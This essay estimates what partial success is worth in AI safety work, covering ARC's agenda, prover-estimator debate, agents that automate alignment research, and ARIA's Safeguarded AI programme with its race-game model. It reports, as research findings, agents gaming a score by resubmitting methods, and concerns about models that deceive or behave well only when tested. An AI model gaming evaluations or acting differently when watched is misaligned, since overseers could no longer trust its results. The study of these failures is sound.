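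Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* makes the case for doubt. Matolcsi became sceptical of the agenda after working as a theorist at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for a little over a year. ARC itself, in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections. The second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, notes that it is always a little unclear what it means to have explained a model well enough. ARC made the goal concrete by choosing two tasks that its explanations should make possible: estimating the probability of rare events and detecting when a model behaves normally for an abnormal reason. The second task is the optional ingredient now on hold.

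The ARC summary replies that the posts came before much of what is now central to the agenda. The Matching Sampling Principle sets a clearer standard, since anyone can check whether an estimator beats sampling, but ARC has fully met it only in simple cases. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, the team moved to randomly initialised networks after earlier work on estimating rare events. Starting with an easier case is normal in mathematics, though it makes it harder to judge how far the work is from handling a real model.

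In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC is that developers could be applying existing methods better. Someone who could help them do so might achieve more that way than by proving theorems about random networks.

### A debate protocol that works under stated conditions

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, breaking it into smaller claims until a person can check one of them. But a dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so hard that an honest opponent cannot find the false one.

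For example, suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but a dishonest debater can insist that it is, divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains no factors. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which one without factoring the number, and that could take too long on any computer.

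*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and bets that its probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until a person judges the last one. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% probability of being true, and the prover has no reliable way to profit from betting.

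The theorem has two halves. An honest prover can win if the argument meets certain conditions, and an estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a lower average score without using vastly more computation. Two of the conditions do most of the work:

- **Provability:** the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it might have to defend.
- **Stability:** small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ, where a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

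If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most studies do is fairly stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the chance of overturning the majority is at most four times the chance of error in each study (ρ = 4), so a 5% chance of error gives at most a 20% chance of overturning it. A long mathematical proof is much less stable because a single wrong step can invalidate it.

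The theorem also assumes that people judge the final question correctly. Using it to predict how trained systems behave also requires assuming that training settles into a particular equilibrium, in which the estimator plays its best response to the prover. Even under these assumptions, the prover answers most but not all questions correctly.

An estimator who only counts these conditions would miss that their failures have different consequences. If an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe. However, it may reward a false answer if people make systematic errors in the final round.

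The method may also require many debates and a lot of computation. Getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, where d is the number of times the argument is divided. With ρ at 4, that is 64 debates when d is 3 and about a million when d is 10. The bound on the estimator's computation grows even faster with q, the number of subclaims per level. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

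An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the corrected definition. Anyone who valued the original result as a finished theorem was overconfident, so the estimated value of a tier based on a new proof should account for the chance that the proof is wrong.

The debate protocol is only one component of a safe system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the wider argument for safety through debate has "a lot more holes to fill", and their advice for experiments with language models is qualitative. A later paper, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), adds that honest debaters who follow the rules can still reveal information they should not, so even full success at making debaters honest would not solve that problem.

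### AI agents that reduce measurable failures

The results from ARC and the debate researchers are mostly theoretical. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report something closer to a working tool in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

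For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, tested them and shared the results. They tried to improve small, openly available models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test data, and a method failed if it significantly worsened the model's general abilities.

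The score is itself a graded outcome. For each benchmark, it measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method closes:

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

If a model improves from 60% to 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. That mean drops to zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve, which made it harder to get a good result by solving only part of the problem.

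For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods selected for further testing kept that gain on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost every failure in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. But in two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because they, unlike the humans, could revise their methods after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck will have inflated it. Still, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests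 they needed little human direction on tasks like these.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most involved resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using around 2,400 training examples, it brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten failures in about 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This test makes the result more relevant to real products than tests on small models alone would, although the early version had already received some alignment training.

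The main restriction is that someone must already know about a failure and be able to measure it. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to check, such as supervising AI on tasks beyond human ability. Debate is meant to solve that problem. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

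Christiano also warns in his post that training against visible bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid penalties. The unseen benchmark and the audits are evidence against the simplest form of this worry, since the models improved on tests that the agents had not optimised for. These results are weaker evidence about future models that could recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

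### Turning a result into a tier

An estimator can grade results like these by asking what the researchers assumed, which restrictions must still be removed or components added before the results apply to a real system, and who could use them now.

| | Random networks | Prover-estimator debate | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What was assumed?** | Random weights, bell-curve inputs, wide networks of fixed depth | Stable arguments, a prover that knows the answers, reliable human judges, training that reaches equilibrium | Known failures with benchmarks that measure them well |
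| **What remains?** | Extending the method to trained models and real inputs, and supplying the other ingredients | Showing that real arguments are stable, training debaters, completing the wider safety argument | Finding failures without benchmarks, testing whether fixes last |
| **Who could use it now?** | Researchers working on estimation | Researchers designing debate experiments | Developers and researchers fixing known failures |

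The number of remaining steps is little help by itself in judging what a partial result is worth. Going from random weights to trained ones is a single step, but it may be most of ARC's problem. The worth of a partial result also depends on whether all the missing parts have to work before anyone benefits.

On agenda A's ladder, the automated researchers would fit the "useful tool" tier, worth 5 units if developers would not soon have built something similar anyway. If all work stopped today, the other two results would fall close to "nothing", because no developer could use them to make a deployed model safer. Researchers do use them. For instance, Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. But the value of that use depends almost entirely on what the researchers achieve later, and the higher tiers already include that value, so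 giving the early result its own value would count the same benefit twice.

A result with no immediate use can still change the probabilities of the higher tiers. Suppose agenda A starts with a study of toy models that has a 40% chance of success, and that no useful outcome is possible if it fails. Success would raise the chance of a full solution from 1% to 2.5%, of a limited guarantee from 5% to 12.5%, and of a useful tool from 20% to 50%. The agenda would then be worth 25 + 7.5 + 2.5 = 35 units before costs, compared with zero if the study failed. The average is 0.4 × 35 = 14 units, the same as before.

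The study can save money, though it does not add to that average. Agenda A costs 11 units in total. If the study costs 2.75 of those units and the funder stops when it fails, the average cost is 2.75 + 0.4 × 8.25 = 6.05 units. The expected net gain rises from 3 units to 7.95.

This is a reason to care about Christiano's view that, if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. An early failure saves a funder money only if the funder recognises it at the time. ARC's "huge red flag" is a start, but the summary does not specify how long the failure would have to continue or which toy problems would be decisive.

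## What value did ARIA's first Safeguarded AI thesis give to partial success?

David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, set out what different degrees of success would be worth but gave no probability for any of them. Christiano, by contrast, has given a numerical estimate of ARC's chance of full success, but not of the value of its lesser milestones.

ARIA is a public agency that funds attempts at scientific and technological breakthroughs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 allows it to give particular weight to the potential benefits of research that "carries a high risk of failure". The agency has committed more than £500 million to its 15 programmes, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026).

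Each ARIA programme begins with a programme thesis, a public document that sets out the programme's bet, what it will fund and what would count as success. As ARIA describes the process, a programme director collects feedback from researchers and publishes the thesis. ARIA's leaders then take advice from outside reviewers and decide whether to approve the programme. The director can later shut down projects that reach a dead end. This process does not require the director to estimate the chance of success.

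### The gatekeeper and its three technical areas

Version 1.1 of the thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI run something like a power grid only after a proof that it will stay within agreed safety limits. AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and would search for the proof. Developers would train the controlling AI to be easy to verify. One such limit is a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing.

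ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) set the budget at £59 million over four years. Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to refute a sceptical claim.

| Area | Claim to refute | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians build models and specifications of systems such as power grids or epidemics |
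| Machine Learning | Even with a specification, an AI that provably meets it could not compete economically | A controller for an important complex system, tested in simulation, that has verified safety bounds and beats uncertified ones on performance and resilience |
| Applications | Even if such AI existed, nobody would use it, because mainstream AI would win the market | An organisation that keeps such a system in real production use |

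According to the thesis, success with any one of these demonstrations would make the programme valuable, and success with all three would show "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". Transformative AI here means AI that could change the world more than the industrial revolution did.

The thesis can be read as an outcome ladder with three tiers, for no successes, one or two, and all three. The middle tier is very wide, since it includes both a modelling tool that a few epidemiologists use and a working tool plus a verified grid controller. Calling these outcomes "valuable" doesn't indicate how much either is worth.

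An estimator could split that tier by using the order built into the sceptical claims, two of which begin with "even if". A controller needs a specification to satisfy, and a deployment needs a controller. If the areas can succeed only in that order, the chance of succeeding in all three is

P(Scaffolding) × P(Machine Learning, given Scaffolding) × P(Applications, given both)

Agenda A, the invented example, has a chain of the same form. It has a 26% chance of producing at least a useful tool. If it does, it has a 23% chance of going on to a limited guarantee, and from there a 17% chance of reaching a full solution. Multiplying these gives the 1% chance of a full solution. Dalrymple gives no probability for any step in ARIA's chain.

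Success in all three areas would show a path to a full solution but not achieve one, so it would count on agenda A's ladder as a limited guarantee with an improved chance of a full solution.

### Is success in one area really valuable?

Some people outside ARIA valued one part of Dalrymple's ideas without believing in the rest. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which discusses a plan that preceded the thesis, one commenter is keen to see a narrow technical part tested but finds the surrounding plan unconvincing. If that part worked, the commenter's hope would come mostly from other uses for it. This supports the idea that a component can have value even if the full plan fails.

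The value of success in Machine Learning is harder to judge. Dalrymple warns that such success would make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents, since a method for making AI follow any specification would also work for a bad one. The thesis therefore requires secure facilities and a careful review before any release. Without those controls, success in this area might have no value.

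The standard for success also moved. In a later text, still labelled version 1.1, Dalrymple broadened Machine Learning to include estimates that are guaranteed to be right only in the limit, alongside proved bounds. This made the area's goal easier to reach, but a result that only just met the new standard would be worth less than a proof. (In November 2025 ARIA went further and decided not to invest in the specialised AI systems planned for this area, as it announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).)

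The thesis does give a rough value for Applications, where it aims for a demonstration in a field in which full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. A demonstration would secure only part of that value. Suppose full deployment is worth £2 billion and a successful demonstration makes it 10 percentage points more likely. The demonstration is then worth £200 million, and it would need a 30% chance of success to justify spending £59 million on economic grounds alone. If it made deployment 50 points more likely, a 6% chance would be enough. The thesis gives no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether the programme meets either threshold.

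### Problem sizes from n1 to n5

The thesis has a finer scale for applications. Dalrymple wanted problems that come in different sizes, where the size might be the number of things in the model:

- **n1:** almost trivial.
- **n2:** solvable by analysis, but tricky.
- **n3:** useful in practice, but routine for existing methods.
- **n4:** at the limit of what seems practical today.
- **n5:** a game-changer if anyone could make it practical.

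For a power grid, n1 might be two generators and a town, and n5 a national network with millions of solar panels and batteries. A research team can report how far up the scale it has got, which is more informative than reporting only whether it has "solved" grid control.

The steps between sizes differ in value. Operators can already handle n3, so a gatekeeper that reached it would add only its guarantee. An operator who distrusts AI might value that guarantee, but most of the economic gain would come from n4 and n5. An estimator who gave each size one point would assign 60% of the total value to problems that existing methods already solve.

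The largest gains could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, which is the scale of benefit ARIA asks for in the thesis. ARIA puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion in 2022/3, so a system that cut this by 3% would save about £210 million a year.

Dalrymple also wanted applications where the science is settled, the behaviour is predictable and an existing controller provides a baseline. These conditions are sensible for a first demonstration, but they make success weaker evidence about harder fields. Reaching n5 on a power grid would show that the method can handle a system with many interacting parts, but much less about whether it works where nobody has a good model yet.

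In August 2024, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), turned the scale into a task for applicants by asking them to write a "curriculum" of test problems, from simple to complex, that would serve as benchmarks for the whole programme. It offered £5.4 million to about ten pilot teams, with a little over £8 million to follow for two to four full teams. As with the toy-model study in agenda A, paying for the cheap stage first lets the funder stop before the expensive one.

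The call also set a lower standard for success in Applications. The thesis defined success as an organisation using the system in production, whereas the call makes use by an operator by 2028 a "stretch goal". The call's aim is to refute the claim that guaranteed safe AI would add no economic value beyond mainstream AI. A convincing trial might do that without anyone adopting the system, so a result that fell short under the thesis could count as a success under the call.

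The call left out verified software, on the grounds that the AI community already considers it possible and valuable. This is an argument about the payoff from funding it, since others were likely to do the work anyway.

### A race between two players

Dalrymple most hopes the programme will change how rivals behave. He argues in the thesis that competing developers or countries could agree to follow a safe path if scientists came to believe that it was feasible and would protect humanity from rogue AI, take less than 15 years, and provide more than 5% of unconstrained AI's economic value in the meantime. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a commentary on the thesis, treats this change in incentives as a key motivation for the work.

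Appendix B of the thesis supports the argument with a game in which two players race to develop advanced AI. Each chooses either safety or mainstream AI. Choosing safety means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period is over, while mainstream AI has no such limit. A player who wins with mainstream AI and no accident gets 1, and both players get 0 if there is any accident.

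The model uses these quantities:

- **T** is the number of years the safe path takes before players can use AI without the restriction.
- **α₀** is the interim dividend, the share of mainstream AI's economic returns that the safe path provides during those years.
- **γ** is the discount factor, the present value of one unit of benefit a year from now. Dalrymple sets it at 1/1.0533, using the US central bank's interest rate at the time.
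- **α** is the share of mainstream AI's total value that the safe path provides over all time.
- **β** is the share of value left to a player who loses the race to an opponent's mainstream AI, if there is no accident. Dalrymple sets it at 10%.

The safe path provides only α₀ of the usual returns for T years and all of them afterwards. With discounting, a share 1 − γ^T of all future value falls within the first T years and γ^T falls after them. So

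α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

For a successful programme, Dalrymple assumes a wait of 10 years and a dividend of 16.9%. At that discount rate, 40.5% of all future value falls within the first 10 years and 59.5% later. The safe path then provides

α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

Four more assumptions complete the model. The chance of an accident is 50% with mainstream AI and 0.6% with the safe design. If both players make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A player who chooses the safe design against a rival who chooses mainstream AI has a 5% chance of winning. The loser of a race that ends in a safe design still gets 99% of what the winner gets, because the design is meant to serve everybody.

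| Own choice | Rival's choice | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 0.994 × (0.663 + 0.657) ÷ 2 | 0.66 |
| Safety | Mainstream | 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | Safety | 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 | 0.51 |
| Mainstream | Mainstream | 0.5 × (1 + 0.10) ÷ 2 | 0.28 |

If the rival chooses safety, a player gets 0.66 by also choosing safety and 0.51 by choosing mainstream AI. If the rival chooses mainstream AI, a player gets 0.28 by doing the same and 0.08 by choosing safety. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both players choose safety and one where both choose mainstream AI, because in each case neither player can gain by switching alone.

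Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects to be abandoned should go after the hare.

A player who chooses safety gains 0.15 if the rival also chooses it and loses 0.20 if the rival does not, so safety is the better choice only if the rival is at least 0.20 ÷ 0.35 = 57% likely to choose it. This threshold depends partly on β. If the loser of a mainstream race kept 50% of the value instead of 10%, the threshold would fall to 41%, because a player left behind would lose less.

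Even a successful programme would therefore only make cooperation possible. The players would still need a reason to trust each other. Scaffolding may help provide one, a benefit that the model omits. Dalrymple wants Scaffolding's tools to be open so that rivals can check proofs about each other's AI systems.

### How long could the players wait?

Dalrymple does not give a formula for the point at which cooperation becomes stable, but it follows from the assumptions above. Both players will stick to safety if the payoff for doing so is at least the payoff for defecting:

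0.989α ≥ 0.475 + 0.049α

This gives α ≥ 0.505. Safety is stable only if the safe path provides at least about half of mainstream AI's total value. With a 5% dividend, the longest wait that satisfies the condition is the T for which

γ^T = (0.505 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.479

or about 14.2 years.

That is close to the thesis's "under 15 years", but the thesis's two limits are slightly inconsistent. A 15-year wait with a 5% dividend gives α = 0.486, which is slightly too low. At 15 years, the dividend would have to be about 8.6%.

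Cooperation depends far more on the length of the wait than on the size of the dividend. The players could wait 13.1 years with no dividend, and a dividend of 5% of economic value adds only about one year. A 20% dividend extends the limit to 18.5 years. A research team that cut three years from the timetable would do more for cooperation than one that raised the dividend from 5% to 15%.

The thesis marks three points on a chart of the wait against the dividend. The values of α and the confidence levels below follow from the same formulas.

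| Situation | Wait | Dividend | α | Type of game | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception before the programme | 30 years | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock | Safety is never the better choice |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt | 87% |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 years | 16.9% | 0.66 | Stag hunt | 57% |

(The later text's description of the chart gives a 20% dividend for the last point, which would raise α only to 0.68.)

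In a deadlock, both players would rather race than cooperate. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when α is between about 0.28 and 0.505, which separates the deadlock from the stag hunt. In that range, both players would be better off if they both chose safety, but each still does better by defecting.

The middle row matters more than the last because players act on what they believe. If a successful programme convinced them that the wait was 13 years, each would need to be 87% sure of the other, which is a lot to expect of rivals in a race.

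In the model, partial success also has a very different value from the one in the main text. Suppose the dividend is 5% and the programme cuts the expected wait from 30 years to 20. The value of α rises from 0.25 to 0.39, but both players still choose mainstream AI, so their expected payoff stays at 0.28. When the wait falls to 14.2 years, cooperation becomes stable, and if they cooperate, their expected payoff rises to 0.50.

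Real progress would probably be worth more than that, because nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Suppose an estimator thinks it equally likely that the players put the accident risk of mainstream AI at 40%, 50% or 70%. The longest stable waits are then about 10, 14 and 25 years, again with a 5% dividend. Cutting the wait to 20 years makes cooperation stable in one of the three cases, so it has some expected value. As the wait gets shorter, the expected value rises in three steps, at about 25, 14 and 10 years, instead of all at once.

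### How much depends on the accident risks?

If a is the accident risk with mainstream AI and s the risk with the safe design, the condition for stable cooperation becomes

α ≥ 1.005 × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − s)

The required share of value is almost exactly the ratio of the two chances of avoiding an accident. β does not appear, because a player deciding whether to break an agreement expects to win the race.

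The table keeps s at 0.6% and changes only the mainstream risk.

| Accident risk with mainstream AI | Lowest α for stable cooperation | Longest wait with a 5% dividend | Longest wait with a 16.9% dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.96 | 0.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 20% | 0.81 | 4.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 30% | 0.71 | 7.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 40% | 0.61 | 10.3 years | 12.4 years |
| 50% | 0.51 | 14.2 years | 17.4 years |
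| 70% | 0.30 | 25.5 years | 35.1 years |

For Dalrymple's successful programme, with its 10-year wait, cooperation is stable only if the mainstream risk is at least 34%. Many people who worry about AI would give a lower number, and Dalrymple may now be one of them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen to 5%. That is an overall estimate, while the model uses the risk under one particular strategy, so the two are not directly comparable. But if players put the mainstream risk at 5%, they would not wait even a year.

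Dalrymple calls the 50% "minimally confident" and derives it from a rule for choosing probabilities under ignorance, not from evidence about AI. The rule picks the distribution whose greatest distance from any alternative is as small as possible. With only two outcomes, accident and no accident, it always gives 50%. The rule would also give 50% for the safe design. The lowest α would then be 1.005, which is impossible, and cooperation would never be stable. The result depends on assuming ignorance about one strategy and confidence about the other, and the thesis does not explain where the 0.6% comes from.

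The safe design's exact accident risk matters much less. If that risk were 10%, the longest wait with a 5% dividend would fall from 14.2 years to 12.1. With a 10-year wait and a 16.9% dividend, the risk could be as high as 24% before cooperation became unstable. The model therefore gives value to partial success in this respect, since the programme would not need near-perfect guarantees to change the players' incentives.

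Dalrymple tests the 50% assumption in a separate chart, but with a discount rate of 1% instead of 5.33%. At the lower rate, players care more about the distant future, so they lose little by waiting 10 years. Cooperation is then stable at any mainstream risk above roughly 9%, compared with 34% at the original rate. With a 50% risk and a 5% dividend, players could wait about 74 years. A government that plans for the long term and a company that answers to investors could therefore disagree about whether to cooperate because of their discount rates alone, even if they accepted every other number in the model.

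### Accidents that are not total

In the model, economic value varies continuously, but there are only two safety outcomes. A player is either "aligned" or has an "accident" worth zero, so a week-long blackout would have to count as either no accident or a total loss. A partial guarantee that turned a catastrophe into a recoverable failure would have no value unless the outcome then counted as "aligned".

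Adding one intermediate outcome makes cooperation harder to sustain. If half of all accidents with mainstream AI left the winner with half of the usual value, winning the race would be worth 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 on average instead of 0.5. Defecting would be more tempting, so the lowest α for stable cooperation would rise to 0.63, and the longest wait that allows it with a 5% dividend would fall from 14.2 years to 9.4. Dalrymple's 10-year programme, with its 16.9% dividend, would still barely qualify, but the 13-year wait that players are supposed to expect would not.

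## What happened to ARIA's tiers when the programme changed course?

In April 2025 the programme was still following Dalrymple's original plan. Nine teams had funding for Applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). For Machine Learning, ARIA funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It planned to give the winner, a non-profit organisation, £18 million to develop the AI systems. It never made that award, and in November 2025 it announced that it had stopped the selection, shortly before applications closed.

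### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award

Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. Dalrymple now thought that general-purpose models would soon gain many of the abilities the £18 million was supposed to buy, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every proposal. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision in a call.

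The payoff had fallen even if the winning team was as likely to succeed as before. Suppose the chance that AI companies would develop the same abilities in time rose from 20% to 90%. ARIA's money would then make a difference in 10% of cases instead of 80%, so success would be worth an eighth as much.

ARIA moved the £18 million to Scaffolding, which it later renamed Tooling. The progress that made specialised AI less valuable also raised the value of these tools, because a model that can write proofs still needs a language to write them in and a program to check them. Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would use the open-source tools in training, since a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests.

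Then, in early 2026, ARIA cancelled the second stage of the applications work, which would have funded full teams to work on power grids and other physical systems. It explained that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous, dual-use AI might not become openly available. The pilot projects continued. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

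### The old and new goals

Ammann published version 2.0 of the thesis in May 2026. Ammann writes that the programme changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical areas** | Scaffolding, Machine Learning, Applications | Tooling, Applications |
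| **First applications** | Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
| **Success during the programme** | Any one of three demonstrations; all three would show a path to safe transformative AI | Convincing demonstrations on important systems, and the tools that make them possible |
| **Largest hoped-for effect** | Rivals agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees | Others build on the tools until verification is cheap and common |
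| **How it grades progress** | Problem sizes from n1 to n5 | Scope and scale |
| **Probability of each outcome** | None | None |

Ammann describes three routes to impact. The direct route is the verified systems the programme produces. The ecosystem route is what researchers and companies later build with its open-source tools, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come from this route. The discursive route is a change in what engineers, governments and standards bodies believe is possible. This third route keeps a weaker form of the old top tier, in which a scientific consensus would have led rivals to cooperate.

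All three routes can happen at once, so they are not tiers. A verified firewall could protect a power company, give other teams reusable code and convince a regulator. An estimator would have to either define a tier for each combination or add up the three values without counting any benefit twice. Only the direct route will be easy to measure by the time the programme finishes at the end of 2027.

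Progress within Applications has two axes, scope and scale. Scope is the kind of system that researchers can model and verify, from simple programs with discrete states to systems that combine software with hardware, physical processes and neural networks. Scale is how close a verified result comes to real use, from toy examples and isolated lemmas, through components and whole systems, to code that survives maintenance, integration and deliberate attacks. Verified software has reached the far end of the scale axis before. In a project by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components running on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

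The old n1 to n5 sizes ranked problems within one field. The new axes also allow comparisons between fields but, like the three scales for guarantees, do not combine into a single ranking. A proof about a toy power grid with a neural controller has more scope than a verified login server, but the server has more scale. Ammann does not say how to weigh scope against scale.

### Eight projects and £22 million

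ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, the first large test of the new plan. That is more than twice the roughly £8 million it had planned for the cancelled stage of Applications. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

Under ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals, "blue teams" work in eight-week sprints to build security software and prove that it has certain properties. After six weeks of building, an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break the result. The blue team uses the last week to study the red team's report and choose its next target.

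The call favours targets with a "tractability ladder", where early results are useful by themselves and prepare for harder ones. One example is SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote servers. The minimum is a verified version of the parts that read incoming data, set up the connection and authenticate the user. That alone could prevent some of the worst attacks, in which an intruder runs code without logging in. A more ambitious version adds the part that runs several channels over one connection. The stretch goal is a complete server that could replace existing ones.

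The call estimates that a robust solution to cyber defence would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020 and attributes 30–40% of such losses to purely technical attacks, which gives £1.5–2 trillion. If the losses are taken as £1 trillion a year, the eight projects would repay their £22 million by preventing about 1/45,000 of one year's losses. Almost any project with some chance of helping would pass that test, so the figure cannot show which of the eight deserves the money. An estimator would also need the value of each smaller result, such as the SSH server, and the chance that people would install it.

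By late 2026 ARIA had published more about the schedule than about results. The first sprint was due to begin on 1 September, which puts the interim milestone, after three sprints, around mid-February 2027. ARIA's programme page describes the eight projects but gives no sprint results. More teams may join, since Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further round whose applicants were due to hear by 30 November. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks each theory project as active or closed, but that label alone does not show whether a closed project achieved its aim.

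### How the same changes would affect agenda A

Agenda A can go through similar changes, one after another. The payoff of 5 units for its useful tool already allows for a 50% chance that somebody else will build it. If that chance rises to 90%, the payoff falls to 1 unit. Next, political obstacles halve the chance of a full solution, and the lost half a percentage point is added to the chance of the limited guarantee. Finally, the researchers concentrate on the guarantee and raise its chance to 12%.

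| Stage | Full solution | Limited guarantee | Useful tool | Total before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 5% × 60 = 3 | 20% × 5 = 1 | **14** |
| Others will probably build the tool | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 5% × 60 = 3 | 20% × 1 = 0.2 | **13.2** |
| Full solution becomes half as likely | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 5.5% × 60 = 3.3 | 20% × 1 = 0.2 | **8.5** |
| Researchers concentrate on the guarantee | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 12% × 60 = 7.2 | 20% × 1 = 0.2 | **12.4** |

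The guarantee supplied 21% of the agenda's value at first and supplies 58% at the end. If all 11 units of cost still lie ahead, a funder should stop at the third stage and continue at the fourth. (A funder who has already spent some of the money should count only what remains.)

The last row is also the easiest to abuse, because nothing in the table shows whether 12% is an honest forecast. An estimator who wanted to defend the agenda could bring the total back to 11 just by claiming that the new focus raised the chance of a guarantee to 9.7%.

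### What could the 2024 thesis have priced in?

The risk that others would develop the same AI was foreseeable, even though ARIA expects every programme to pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention" and Dalrymple argued that very little research aimed at quantitative guarantees. The gatekeeper design already relied on adapted versions of leading AI models, so an estimator could have asked how soon such models would need no adapting. Of the three open questions listed in the thesis, the only one specific to Machine Learning is whether the UK could attract strong enough participants. Dalrymple could have included the risk without predicting a date. Even a 30% chance that companies would develop the AI first would have cut the area's expected payoff by 30% and given ARIA a reason to check the estimate regularly.

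Dalrymple could also have accounted for part of the political risk. In the thesis's model of a race, two rivals may fail to cooperate even after the programme succeeds. The top tier's probability is therefore the chance of technical success multiplied by the chance that rivals cooperate if it happens. If the chance of technical success is 20% and the chance of cooperation is 50%, the top tier's probability is 10%. If the chance of cooperation falls to 10%, that probability falls to 2%, although the technology is just as promising. Dalrymple gave neither number, and Ammann said that agreement has become "less likely" without giving a figure for before or after.

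The hypothesis about openly available AI is harder to trace. The 2024 thesis lists it neither among its modelling assumptions nor among its open questions, though its secrecy requirement for Machine Learning is consistent with a hope that dangerous methods could be contained. Because the assumption was not written down, it is hard to account for when estimating the programme's value.

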